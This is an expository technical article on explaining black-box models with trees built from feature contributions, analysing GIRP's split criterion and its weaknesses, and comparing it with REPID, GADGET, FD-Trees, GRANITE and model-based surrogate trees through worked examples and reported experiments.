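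For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out a random selection of them, and fits coefficients in the same way. These coefficients can explain one photograph, but they can't be combined into a matrix covering many photographs, because the twelfth patch in one has no counterpart in the next. Yang and colleagues therefore used a second neural network to label the regions of each photograph as "bed", "floor", "window pane" and so on, so that each label could be a column. However, the tree can only include objects that the labelling network recognises, and any labelling mistakes carry over into the tree.

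Filling the matrix can take much longer than growing the tree. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network. At ten minutes each, 400 photographs would take nearly three days. For forests and other tree ensembles, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a faster method that uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly. Estimating them by sampling to a similar precision would have taken years of computer time even on the paper's smallest data set. Yang and colleagues, who published GIRP a year earlier, used LIME to explain their own random forest.

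That choice matters because GIRP averages contributions over many cases. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) warns that LIME's coefficients are not additive, so their sum is not a sound measure of a feature's global importance. It cites earlier research in which aggregated LIME explanations did not reliably represent a model's overall behaviour, and reports that Shapley values do not have this problem. GIRP accepts either kind of contribution, so a user can avoid the problem by using Shapley values.

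### Split strength

A split on feature $i$ divides the samples into a left group $S_L$ and a right group $S_R$. For a yes-or-no feature the question is whether the feature is present. For a number it is whether the value falls below some threshold, and for a category it is whether the value belongs to some subset. Yang and colleagues then compute

$$G = \frac{1}{|S_L|}\sum_{j \in S_L} c_j^i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{j \in S_R} c_j^i$$

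which is the average contribution of feature $i$ in the left group minus its average contribution in the right group. The absolute value $|G|$ is the split strength. GIRP computes it for every possible split on every feature, keeps the strongest, and repeats the search within each of the two groups. As in CART, the search is greedy.

A surrogate tree scores every feature by how well it separates the black box's outputs, whereas GIRP scores each feature by how well it separates that feature's own contributions. For a linear model with yes-or-no features, the strength of a GIRP split equals the model's weight for that feature. For example, if a missed payment adds 10 points and a share $p$ of applicants have missed one, the contribution is $10(1-p)$ for those who have and $-10p$ for those who have not. The split strength is the difference between these contributions, which is 10 for any $p$.

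### An example with eight applicants

For example, a lender's model might give a score of 20 to anyone who has not missed a payment. Applicants who have missed one score 40 if their debt is at most 40% of income and 80 if it is higher. The eight applicants below have an average score of 40. The last two columns show Shapley values calculated with these eight people as the reference population.

| Applicant | Missed payment | Debt | Score | Contribution of missed payment | Contribution of debt |
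|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 10% | 20 | −15 | −5 |
| B | no | 30% | 20 | −15 | −5 |
| C | no | 50% | 20 | −25 | +5 |
| D | no | 70% | 20 | −25 | +5 |
| E | yes | 10% | 40 | +15 | −15 |
| F | yes | 30% | 40 | +15 | −15 |
| G | yes | 50% | 80 | +25 | +15 |
| H | yes | 70% | 80 | +25 | +15 |

At the root GIRP has four splits to compare:

| Question | Average contribution if no | Average contribution if yes | Split strength |
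|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment? | −20 | +20 | 40 |
| Debt above 20%? | −10 | +3.3 | 13.3 |
| Debt above 40%? | −10 | +10 | 20 |
| Debt above 60%? | −3.3 | +10 | 13.3 |

The question about missed payments gives the strongest split, so it comes first. Among the four applicants who have missed a payment, the strongest split is debt above 40%, where the average contribution of debt goes from −15 to +15, a strength of 30. Among the other four, the same question has a strength of 10. After these splits, the applicants within each group have identical contributions, so no further split has any strength.

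```
Missed a payment?                (strength 40)
├─ no:  Debt above 40%?          (strength 10)
└─ yes: Debt above 40%?          (strength 30)
```

The tree correctly shows that debt matters more after a missed payment. But the split on the "no" branch is misleading, because the model gives all four of those applicants a score of 20 regardless of debt. Applicant C's debt has a contribution of +5 because a Shapley value also counts the ordering in which debt comes first. In that ordering, C's payment record is not yet fixed, and a debt of 50% raises the average score from 40 to 50. GIRP does not recompute contributions inside each branch, so it still uses this +5 on the "no" branch, where no applicant has missed a payment.

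### Pruning and the choice of size

GIRP grows the tree until it reaches a maximum depth or a minimum number of samples per node, and then prunes it. Yang and colleagues adapt CART's method by replacing the reduction in error with split strength:

$$G_\lambda(T) = \sum_{t \in T} |G(t)| - \lambda |T|$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of splits in the tree and $\lambda$ is the penalty per split. For each split, the algorithm calculates the average strength of the splits in the subtree that starts there. It removes the subtree with the lowest average, recalculates, and repeats until only the root node remains. The result is a series of nested trees, each of which is the best pruned tree for some range of $\lambda$.

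In the example, the subtree averages are 10 for the debt split on the "no" branch, 30 for the debt split on the "yes" branch, and $(40+30+10)/3 \approx 26.7$ for the whole tree. The algorithm removes the split of strength 10 first, then the split of strength 30, then the root. A penalty between 10 and 30 therefore leaves two splits, and a penalty between 30 and 40 leaves one. Averaging over subtrees can keep a weak split that has strong splits below it. For example, a split of strength 5 with two splits of strength 30 below it has a subtree average of about 21.7.

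To choose among the nested trees, GIRP uses samples that it set aside before growing the tree. It sends them down each tree and computes, for every split,

$$G_{\text{validation}}(t) = \operatorname{sgn}(G(t))\left(\text{left average} - \text{right average}\right)$$

with both averages taken over the contributions of the held-out samples. The sign function makes the direction matter. If a feature contributed more on the right side in the growing data and more on the left side in the held-out data, the split gets a negative score. GIRP adds up the scores in each tree and selects the tree with the highest total.

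### Thresholds that the criterion cannot choose

Split strength compares two averages without regard to how many samples lie behind each. For numerical features this can leave the threshold undetermined. Suppose a feature $x$ takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often and contributes $a \cdot x$ to the prediction. Below a threshold $t$ the average contribution is $at/2$, and above it the average is $a(1+t)/2$. The split strength is

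$$\frac{a(1+t)}{2} - \frac{at}{2} = \frac{a}{2}$$

at every threshold. A split at 0.01 is as strong as a split at 0.5.

CART does not have this difficulty. *Distributional Random Forests* (2020) shows that minimising squared error, as CART does for numerical outcomes, is the same as maximising

$$\frac{n_L n_R}{n^2}\left(\overline{Y}_L - \overline{Y}_R\right)^2$$

where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the sizes of the two groups, $n$ is their sum, and $\overline{Y}_L$ and $\overline{Y}_R$ are their average outcomes. The factor in front penalises uneven splits. With the contributions $a \cdot x$ as the outcomes, the expression equals $t(1-t)a^2/4$, which is largest at $t = 1/2$. *Analyzing CART* (2019) describes the rule in another way: CART looks for the step function most strongly correlated with the outcome. For a straight line, the best step is in the middle.

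With real data, contributions scatter around the line, and in GIRP this scatter determines the threshold. If the scatter of 1,000 samples has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the averages of two groups of 500 has a standard error of about $0.063\sigma$. With groups of 20 and 980, it is $0.226\sigma$, more than three times as large. A search for the biggest difference will therefore tend to choose a threshold near the edge of the feature's range, where small groups produce large differences by chance. Even CART has this problem when the signal is weak. According to *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026), Morgan and Messenger observed it in 1973, and Breiman and his colleagues named it "end-cut preference". The paper extends an earlier result to show that the preference persists even when the outcome varies with the feature, as long as the variation within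 a node is smaller than the noise. GIRP lacks the factor that restrains CART, so its thresholds should be more prone to this problem.

Even without noise, a curved relationship can push GIRP's split toward the edge. If the contribution is $a \cdot x^2$, the split strength is $a(1+t)/3$, which rises with the threshold, so GIRP takes the highest threshold that the minimum node size permits. If each node must hold at least 5% of the samples, the tree splits at 0.95, while CART's criterion would choose about 0.64. GIRP does find the right threshold when contributions jump. For example, if the contribution is zero below 0.4 and constant above it, split strength is greatest at exactly 0.4.

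A yes-or-no feature has only one possible split, so the missing weight cannot misplace its threshold, but it still affects which feature is chosen. When an absent word contributes zero, the strength of a split on a word is the size of the word's average contribution in the documents that contain it. In a set of 1,000 documents, a word that appears in 50 with an average contribution of 0.30 ranks above a word that appears in 500 with an average of 0.20. CART's factor would reverse the order, giving about 0.004 for the rare word and 0.010 for the common one. Yang and colleagues say they want rules that "affect a substantial portion of data", but their formula does not measure that portion, so only the minimum node size keeps out rarer features.

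Numerical features are also at a disadvantage against yes-or-no features. A feature that raises a score steadily by 100 points over its range has a split strength of 50, so a yes-or-no feature worth 60 points will appear above it in the tree.

### Interactions that average to zero

Now take the model from the discussion of greedy surrogates, which answers 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. Each feature is on half the time, independently of the other. The average output is 1/2, and fixing one feature leaves the average at 1/2. Whichever feature comes first in the Shapley calculation therefore adds nothing, and the feature that comes after it adds the whole gap of plus or minus 1/2. Averaging the two orders gives each feature half the gap:

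| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output | Contribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | −1/4 |
| off | on | 1 | +1/4 |
| on | off | 1 | +1/4 |
| on | on | 0 | −1/4 |

A split on feature 1 puts one contribution of −1/4 and one of +1/4 on each side, so both averages and the split strength are zero. The same is true of feature 2. Neither feature has any strength at the root, even though together they completely determine the output. Ranking features by average absolute contribution would give each 1/4 and show that both matter.

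The interaction appears one level down. Where feature 1 is off, turning feature 2 on moves its contribution from −1/4 to +1/4, a strength of 1/2. Where feature 1 is on, the strength is the same but the direction is reversed. GIRP can reach these splits because it continues past weak ones, and the three-split tree's average strength of 1/3 helps keep the root from being pruned. This is an advantage over the greedy surrogate algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, which stops when no split has any gain.

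GIRP has a further advantage here if it uses exact Shapley values. A feature that the model ignores always contributes exactly zero, so it cannot be chosen for the root split by chance. The contributions of the two interacting features will rarely balance perfectly in a finite sample. With 1,000 samples, their chance imbalance gives a split strength of roughly 0.016, which is higher than that of an ignored feature but lower than that of a feature with even a modest effect of its own. Such a feature would then be used for the root split, and someone who read only the top of the tree would see it and miss the two that decide most of the output. Yang and colleagues correctly say that their algorithm can model interactions between features, but the tree may show them well below the top, where readers look for the most important features.

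### Why the trees stay small

Held-out selection mostly guards against splits that fail to replicate, and does less to limit the size of the tree. The total $G_{\text{validation}}$ has no penalty per split, so any split whose difference has the same sign in the held-out data raises the total, however small the difference. In the example with eight applicants, a held-out group with the same mix of people would again give strengths of 40, 30 and 10. The three trees would score 80, 70 and 40, so GIRP would keep all three splits, including the one about debt among people whose debt has no effect on their score.

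A split that reflects only noise is about equally likely to have a positive or a negative held-out difference, so on average it does not lower the total. In CART, such a split usually raises the held-out error, which favors smaller trees in the selection. In GIRP, the penalty $\lambda$ does not have this effect, because it is used only to generate the candidate trees. The total also gives a split of 20 samples the same weight as a split of all the samples.

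Compactness must therefore come mainly from the two limits on growth, which Yang and colleagues say they chose empirically for each problem. They set the maximum depth to 100 in all three experiments, which is far too deep to keep a tree readable, so the effective limit is the minimum node size, which was 20, 50 or 100 samples. With 400 samples and at least 20 in each node, a tree can have at most 20 leaves before pruning.

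### Rooms, newsgroup posts and intensive care

Yang and colleagues tried GIRP on three kinds of data and three kinds of model.

| Task | Model | Source of contributions | Minimum node size | Prominent splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising rooms | deep neural network | LIME, on labelled regions | 20 | cabinet, sofa, bed, toilet |
| Sorting newsgroup posts | random forest of 500 trees | LIME, on words | 50 | "Posting", "rutgers", "com" |
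| Predicting death in intensive care | recurrent neural network | the network's own weights | 100 | palliative care, perinatal jaundice |

The first experiment used a network that recognises scenes in photographs. Yang and colleagues took 100 pictures each of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, and recorded the network's probabilities for the four categories. They added noise to one labelled region at a time and used the changes in probability to estimate each object's contribution. GIRP then grew one tree per category. The most discriminating object was the cabinet for kitchens, the sofa for living rooms, the bed for bedrooms and the toilet for bathrooms. The selected trees usually had 5 to 10 levels, and the paper shows the first four.

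Further down, the combination of sofa, cushion and fireplace identified living rooms with an accuracy of 0.958, and cabinet, stove and dishwasher identified kitchens with an accuracy of 1. These figures may rest on very few pictures. For example, 23 correct pictures out of 24 would give an accuracy of 0.958. If the kitchen node held only the minimum of 20 pictures, its result would still be compatible with a true accuracy of about 86%.

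Yang and colleagues concluded that the network relied on the right objects, because the trees matched common sense. That match is fairly weak evidence that the trees describe the network. Beds are the best sign of a bedroom, so a tree grown from the true room labels would probably start with the same objects.

The second experiment is more informative because the right answer was surprising. Ribeiro and colleagues had already used explanations of individual posts to find that a classifier sorting "Christianity" from "Atheism" relied on words unrelated to religion. Yang and colleagues asked whether this was true across the whole collection. They trained a random forest of 500 trees, with 0.92 accuracy on test posts, and built the contribution matrix with LIME. The most important words in the resulting tree were "Posting", "rutgers" and "com", while "God" and "Christians" appeared only at lower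 levels.

The tree is consistent with what is known about the data. Ribeiro and colleagues found that "Posting", which is part of the email header, occurs almost only in the atheism class, so it is a useful feature for a forest. *LIME*, a web page that introduces the method of that name, describes a forest of the same size, trained on the same two newsgroups, that classified a test post correctly but for the wrong reasons. Yang and colleagues judged that the forest would do badly on new articles, and recommended training text classifiers on several collections to avoid learning patterns specific to one.

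Reading single explanations could have given a different impression. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) tested LIME on a simpler classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME repeatedly selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the paper described as relevant. For another, it selected uninformative words. Someone who saw only the first post's explanation might have trusted the classifier. A tree built from all the posts makes that judgment depend less on which post a person happens to see.

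In the third experiment, the black box was a network that was already partly readable. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a recurrent neural network, one that processes a sequence step by step, for medical records. It assigns a weight $\alpha_j$ to each past visit $j$ and a set of weights $\beta_j$ to the details of that visit. The contribution of diagnosis code $k$ at visit $j$ to the predicted outcome is

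$$\alpha_j W\left(\beta_j \odot W_{\text{emb}}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k}$$

where $W_{\text{emb}}[:,k]$ is the list of numbers that represents the code inside the network, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $W$ converts the result into a score. The last factor, $x_{j,k}$, is 1 if the visit's record contains the code and 0 if it does not, so an absent code contributes nothing. On records of 263,683 patients, RETAIN predicted heart failure about as well as ordinary recurrent networks.

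The formula treats $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ as constants, although the network computes both from the patient's record. It therefore understates the contribution of a diagnosis that matters by changing how much weight the network gives to other diagnoses, and GIRP cannot recover effects missing from the matrix.

Yang and colleagues trained RETAIN to predict death in intensive care from past diagnoses, grouped by how recent they were, in MIMIC, a public database of hospital records. The strongest split was on "convalescence and palliative care in 1 month", and 85.3% of the patients with this code died. Another split associated "other perinatal jaundice in 1 month" with a low risk of death. Yang and colleagues considered both splits reasonable, since palliative care suggests that doctors have run out of treatments and jaundice is seldom fatal. They did not assess the other codes because they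 lacked the medical knowledge.

They also suggested that such trees could lead doctors to new risk factors, but the two splits they discuss show why that requires care. A palliative care code mostly records doctors' existing judgement of the patient's chances. A perinatal diagnosis identifies the patient as a newborn, so the split may reflect the difference between newborns and adults more than the effect of jaundice. The tree can accurately describe what the network uses without identifying anything that affects survival.

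RETAIN was chosen partly because its contributions are unstable. Earlier work by Yang and other colleagues had found that they change when the network is retrained on a new sample of the same data. A global tree might average out some of this variation, but the paper shows only one tree for this task. Comparing trees from several retrained networks would have tested whether it does.

### What Yang and colleagues left open

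The most serious limitation that Yang and colleagues admit is that they had no quantitative measure of the tree's fidelity. Their introduction calls the tree "an approximation of the original machine learning model", but they do not measure how close the approximation is in any of their experiments. The tree leaves out details of the contributions, and they say they do not know how much those details matter to the model's accuracy. One could check the tree's fidelity by placing the model's average output in each leaf and testing the tree as a surrogate. In the example with eight applicants, the tree with two splits would pass this test because its leaf averages of 20, 40 and 80 reproduce every score.

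Yang and colleagues also had no measure of confidence in a split's strength, and proposed repeating the procedure on resampled data to get one. The contribution matrix is difficult to build for speech and images, which may have no obvious features to use as columns. Finally, GIRP handles groups of related features poorly. If a model spreads its reliance on one illness over ten similar diagnosis codes, each code may have a small contribution, and the illness may not appear in the tree. They suggested borrowing the group lasso, a regression technique that selects or drops related features together.

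Published tests of GIRP by other researchers are hard to find. The 2025 survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* presents it as a way to interpret black-box models globally but reports no new evidence on how well it works. Later research has linked local and global explanations in other ways. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) object to how much computation methods like LIME need, since LIME generates 5,000 new data points for every case it explains. Their method, GLEAMS, divides the input space into regions and builds a single global surrogate that supplies both local and global explanations. Because a surrogate produces predictions, users can directly measure how far they differ from the model's. Other methods keep GIRP's use of feature effects but split where a feature's effect changes instead of where its average contribution differs most.

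## Trees that split where a variable's effect changes

Suppose debt raises an applicant's risk score only after a missed payment. A curve of score against debt, averaged over all applicants, would show a moderate rise, too steep for applicants who have not missed a payment and too shallow for those who have. Splitting the applicants into these two groups and plotting a curve for each could describe both accurately. Each curve would be a regional explanation, meaning one that holds for a part of the input space defined by simple rules.

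### Interactions and uneven effects

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, use an earlier definition by Friedman and Popescu, under which features $j$ and $k$ interact in a model $f$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

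The derivative measures how the slope of the output in $x_j$ changes as $x_k$ changes. If feature $j$ does not interact with any other feature, the model is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on $x_j$ and one that depends only on the other features. Changing $x_j$ from one value to another then changes every prediction by the same amount.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's output for a single case changes as one feature varies across its range and the others stay fixed. The average of all the ICE curves is the partial dependence curve, a common global summary of the feature's effect. The ICE curves are parallel when the feature does not interact with others, but interactions give them different shapes, and the average may then resemble none of them.

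Herbinger, Wright and colleagues' algorithm, GADGET, looks for regions in which the curves have similar shapes. It first shifts each curve so that its average height is zero, which removes differences in level. Let $h_i(v)$ be the height of case $i$'s centred curve at value $v$, and $\bar{h}_A(v)$ the average height over the cases in region $A$. The heterogeneity of feature $j$'s effect in the region is

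$$R_j(A) = \sum_{v}\,\sum_{i \in A}\bigl(h_i(v) - \bar{h}_A(v)\bigr)^2$$

where $v$ runs over a grid of values of feature $j$ inside the region. At each grid value, the inner sum is the variance of the centred curves multiplied by the number of cases. GADGET tries every available split, keeps the one that leaves the least total heterogeneity in the two new regions, and repeats the search inside each.

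An effect that is the same for every case does not influence this criterion, however large it is. Adding $10x_1$ or $x_1^2$ to the model changes every centred curve for $x_1$ and their average by the same amount, so the differences stay the same. An ordinary surrogate tree would use splits to approximate the added term. Unlike split strength, the criterion sums over cases, so splitting off a few of them usually improves it only slightly.

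### A feature whose effect changes sign

Suppose a model returns $x_1$ when $x_2$ is positive and $-x_1$ otherwise, and the two features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Half of the ICE curves for $x_1$ then have a slope of 1 and half have a slope of −1. The partial dependence curve is their average, which is flat, so $x_1$ appears to have no effect even though the output is always $x_1$ or $-x_1$.

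Split strength also fails to detect the change, as it did at the root in the earlier model with two yes-or-no features. Each feature's Shapley contribution is half of the output, and these contributions average to zero on both sides of every split. Splitting the root of a surrogate tree gives no gain under CART's criterion either.

GADGET's criterion finds the split immediately. With 100 cases spaced evenly along $x_2$ and a grid of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for $x_1$, the squared difference between each curve and the flat average is $v^2$ at grid value $v$. These squared differences add up to 2.5 per curve, or 250 for all 100 cases.

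| Split | Heterogeneity of $x_1$'s effect below the threshold | Above the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 250 |
| $x_2$ at −0.5 | 0 | 166.7 | 166.7 |
| $x_2$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ at 0.5 | 166.7 | 0 | 166.7 |

The split at zero also makes the effect of $x_2$ steady, because changing $x_2$ within either region does not change the output. Two rules now describe the model: when $x_1$ increases, the output rises by the same amount if $x_2$ is positive, and falls by the same amount otherwise.

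Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a small neural network trained on 500 cases from nearly the same function, with a slope of 3 or −3, a small additional effect and some noise. The global curve for $x_1$ was almost flat. GADGET split once, at −0.003, close to the true threshold of zero, and this removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity in $x_1$'s effect.

A greedy search can still fail when a feature's effect depends on two others together. Suppose $x_1$ has a positive slope when $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same sign and a negative slope when they do not. Splitting on $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone leaves rising and falling curves equally mixed on both sides, and separating them takes both splits.

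### REPID and a separate tree for each feature

The criterion first appeared in *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), a narrower method that grows a separate tree for each feature of interest and splits only on the other features. Each leaf holds a partial dependence curve for its cases.

In the earlier example with eight loan applicants, REPID's tree for debt would need one split, on missed payments. The curve for debt is flat on one side of that split and steps up on the other, so the tree would avoid GIRP's misleading second split on debt.

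REPID measures the share of the original heterogeneity that each split removes. In a simulation, Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 cases in which the slope of $x_2$ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on a yes-or-no feature $x_3$ and on whether $x_1$ was positive. REPID split first on $x_3$, which removed 83.5% of the heterogeneity, and then on $x_1$ in both branches, which removed another 14% and produced four curves.

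On real data the remaining heterogeneity was larger. A forest trained on records of 891 passengers of the *Titanic* predicted who survived, and REPID examined the effect of age. The global curve fell until about age 20 and then flattened. REPID's six regions, defined by sex, class, fare and port of embarkation, gave a more varied picture:

- Women who paid a high fare or travelled in first or second class had a high predicted chance of survival at every age.
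- For women with cheap third-class tickets, the predicted chance fell with age.
- For men in second and third class, it fell steeply between infancy and the age of 20 to 30.

Splitting the passengers into these regions removed 64% of the heterogeneity, so the curves still average over sizeable differences among passengers. The curves describe only the effect of age. Studying the effect of fare would require a new tree, probably with different regions.

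### GADGET and the choice of local effect

GADGET can add up the heterogeneity of several features and grow one tree for all of them. It can also use local effects other than ICE curves, including Shapley values and the small changes in prediction used to compute accumulated local effects (ALE). ALE varies a feature only within a narrow interval around its actual value, which mostly avoids implausible combinations of features.

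The choice of effect type matters when features are strongly correlated. In the 2022 paper, Herbinger and colleagues prove that REPID's criterion contains no covariance term between the feature of interest and the others, but correlation can still affect the splits indirectly, through the model's predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data. In the sign-change simulation, GADGET split first on the correct feature in all 30 runs with every type of effect at correlations up to 0.7. At 0.9, with a neural network as the black box, it did so in 70% of runs with ICE curves, 97% with Shapley values and 100% with ALE. REPID has the same weakness because it uses ICE curves.

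Recalculating Shapley values after each split can help a tree find interactions among three features. Shapley values divide the effect of such an interaction equally, so only a third of it appears in any one feature's contributions. Once a split fixes the condition on one feature, only the other two interact in that region, but the old values still divide the effect three ways. Herbinger and colleagues tested a model in which the slope of one feature depended on a hierarchy of conditions. With XGBoost as the black box, GADGET made the correct second-level splits in 87% of runs when it recalculated the Shapley values, but in only 10% when it did not. GIRP keeps its original contributions, so it may also have trouble with such interactions, although it uses a different splitting rule.

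GADGET can also split on a feature that has no interactions but is correlated with one that does. In another simulation, $x_1$ interacted with $x_2$, and $x_3$ was a noisy copy of $x_2$. GADGET sometimes split on $x_3$ and occasionally on an unrelated fourth feature. To prevent this, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the true outcomes, retrain the model many times, and keep only features whose effects are more heterogeneous in the original model than in nearly all the retrained ones. This screening limited the splits to $x_1$ and $x_2$. But it requires retraining the model, which someone who can only submit inputs to it can't do.

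### Regions where explanation methods agree

Interactions also explain why methods can rank the same features differently. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) compares partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance, which measures how far the output moves when a feature's values are replaced with values from other cases. Partial dependence leaves out a feature's interactions, Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved, and permutation importance credits each of those features with the full interaction. All three methods agree if the model has no interactions.

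The sign-change model shows how large the disagreement can be. Here is the importance of $x_1$ under each method, measured as an average squared effect:

| Method | All inputs | $x_2$ above 0 | $x_2$ at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Permutation importance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Laberge and colleagues' method, FD-Trees, looks for regions where the model is as close as possible to a sum of single-feature effects. One version minimises the squared difference between the model's output and such a sum. The method produces one tree for all features and all three kinds of explanation. The calculation needs a table covering every pair of cases for every feature, so the researchers used samples of 600 cases in their experiments.

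Laberge and colleagues tested the method on 60 forests and boosted ensembles across six data sets. Even random splits reduced disagreement between the explanations, because predictions vary less within a small region and all the explanations shrink in magnitude. They therefore also compared FD-Trees with ordinary surrogate trees, which are CART trees fitted to the models' outputs. The surrogate trees produced the explanations with the smallest magnitudes, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more. A feature's effect can evidently vary even within a region where the model's predictions are similar. GADGET's criterion for ICE curves did about as well as the FD-Tree criteria in many of the comparisons.

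On hourly bicycle rental data, for example, permutation importance ranked whether a day was a working day second among the features, Shapley values ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree for this data split on it first. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the feature mattered because it changed how the hour affected rentals. On the Adult Income data, every FD-Tree for a forest first separated married from unmarried people. Older age lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people but not for unmarried people.

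Researchers from both groups put these methods into a common framework in *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026). *GRANITE* takes two explanation methods and splits the inputs to minimise the difference between their results. Comparing ICE curves with partial dependence targets interactions, as in REPID. GADGET and FD-Trees also fit the framework because they reduce differences caused by how the explanation methods handle interactions.

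GRANITE can also target the other main source of disagreement, how a method fills in the features it lets vary. One method may draw their values from the whole population, while another draws them only from cases similar to the one being explained. The two agree within regions where the features are nearly independent. For a boosted ensemble on the bicycle data, trees of depth one, two and three left 30%, 12% and 4% of the disagreement due to interactions. When GRANITE targeted the disagreement due to filling in, trees of the same depths left 36%, 16% and 11% of it.

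Agreement between methods is a useful check, but it does not prove that an explanation is right, because two methods that query a model about the same implausible inputs can give the same misleading answer. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes more agreement is better, and cite research that uses disagreement to detect irregularities in a model or its data.

Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, reduce disagreement without using regions. They combine interacting features into groups and explain each group as a unit. In the sign-change model, a group containing $x_1$ and $x_2$ would receive the entire output as its contribution. The methods would then agree, but the reader would no longer see that $x_2$ reverses the effect of $x_1$.

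### Trees with small models in their leaves

The leaves of a REPID or GADGET tree contain curves computed from the black box. A model-based tree, such as the SLIM trees in Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison, instead fits a small model, usually linear, to the black box's outputs in each leaf.

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways of growing these trees. SLIM fits linear models on both sides of every possible split and keeps the split with the smallest squared error. The other three, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, first use statistical tests to choose a feature, then look for a threshold. GUIDE tests for patterns in the linear model's errors, while MOB and CTree test whether its coefficients stay stable as a feature changes.

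One simulation used the function $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$, in which the slope of $x_2$ rises smoothly with $x_3$. The black box was XGBoost, and fidelity was the share of variance in its predictions that the tree reproduced on new cases:

| Method | Average number of leaves | Fidelity ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM, strict stopping rule | 2.3 | 0.963 |
| GUIDE, strict stopping rule | 2.3 | 0.963 |
| SLIM, loose stopping rule | 14.3 | 0.991 |
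| GUIDE, loose stopping rule | 14.2 | 0.991 |
| MOB | 12.9 | 0.991 |
| CTree | 14.1 | 0.990 |

The later leaves add little because the first few splits explain most of the interaction. All three features were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the interaction accounts for 15% of the function's variance and a single linear equation reaches an $R^2$ of 0.85. Dividing the range of $x_3$ into $k$ equal parts leaves $1/k^2$ of the interaction's variance unexplained. Two regions leave a quarter, for an $R^2$ of about 0.963, and 16 regions leave less than half a percent, for about 0.999. SLIM's trees reached almost exactly these values when the black box was a linear model with the right interaction term.

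These trees capture abrupt changes much more easily than smooth ones. In a second simulation, the slope of $x_2$ depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether $x_1$ was above its average, so four linear models could describe the function completely. With XGBoost as the black box, SLIM and GUIDE produced exactly four leaves in every run at the loose setting. MOB and CTree tended to split on $x_2$ itself and produced many more leaves, with lower fidelity. Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE when a model treats distinct subgroups differently. For smooth interactions, they prefer MOB or CTree, which gave more consistent trees, but suggest also trying a global model with explicit pairwise terms.

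Curved effects are also a problem for trees with linear models in their leaves. If risk rises with age at an increasing rate, a tree may split on age several times to approximate the curve, even if age does not interact with any other variable. Fitting flexible curves in the leaves would avoid these splits. GADGET also avoids them, because its criterion ignores any effect that is the same for every case.

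### Pooling Shapley values without a tree

*Explainable AI for Trees* studies a whole model without dividing the inputs into regions. It uses its fast Shapley values for tree ensembles to compute each feature's contribution in every case, then plots the contributions together. In a summary plot, each feature has a row with one dot per case, placed by the feature's contribution in that case.

The paper applied this to a model of mortality trained on data from 14,407 people, with 79 features. Many medical measurements mattered little on average but contributed heavily to the predictions for a few people, and these rare effects nearly always raised the predicted risk. A tree with a minimum node size could easily miss these effects, because the people affected might be too few to form a leaf.

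A dependence plot shows one feature's values against its contributions. Interactions appear as vertical spread, because people with the same value can have different contributions. A systolic blood pressure of 180, for instance, raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. For the sign-change model, the plot for $x_1$ would be a cross, with one line rising and the other falling. Colouring the dots by $x_2$ would explain the cross, but the viewer would first have to think to try $x_2$.

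The paper also computes a contribution for each pair of features, which can help locate interactions. In the mortality model, the contribution for age and sex showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women was largest at age 60. With 79 features, there are 3,081 such pairs. The paper also groups people whose predictions have similar explanations, but no if-then rules define who belongs to each group.

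Pooling keeps both the detail and the flaws of every local explanation. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue in *Regional Explanations* that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably identify locally important features, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent. The contribution of +5 for applicant C's debt in the eight-applicant example illustrates this problem.

### What the reader has to take in

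A regional explanation is harder to read than an ordinary decision tree of the same size, because the reader has to learn the rules that define the regions and then a set of curves or coefficients for each one. Laberge and colleagues accept this "higher cognitive load on users" in exchange for a faithful account. For a model with ten features, a tree of depth three can replace the ten global curves with 80 regional ones. In the smooth simulation, SLIM used 14 leaves with about 56 coefficients in total to approximate a function with three terms.

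Splitting the data can also create misleading breaks in the curves. When a tree splits on the hour of the day, the regional curves for hour may break at that threshold even if the model's output changes smoothly there.

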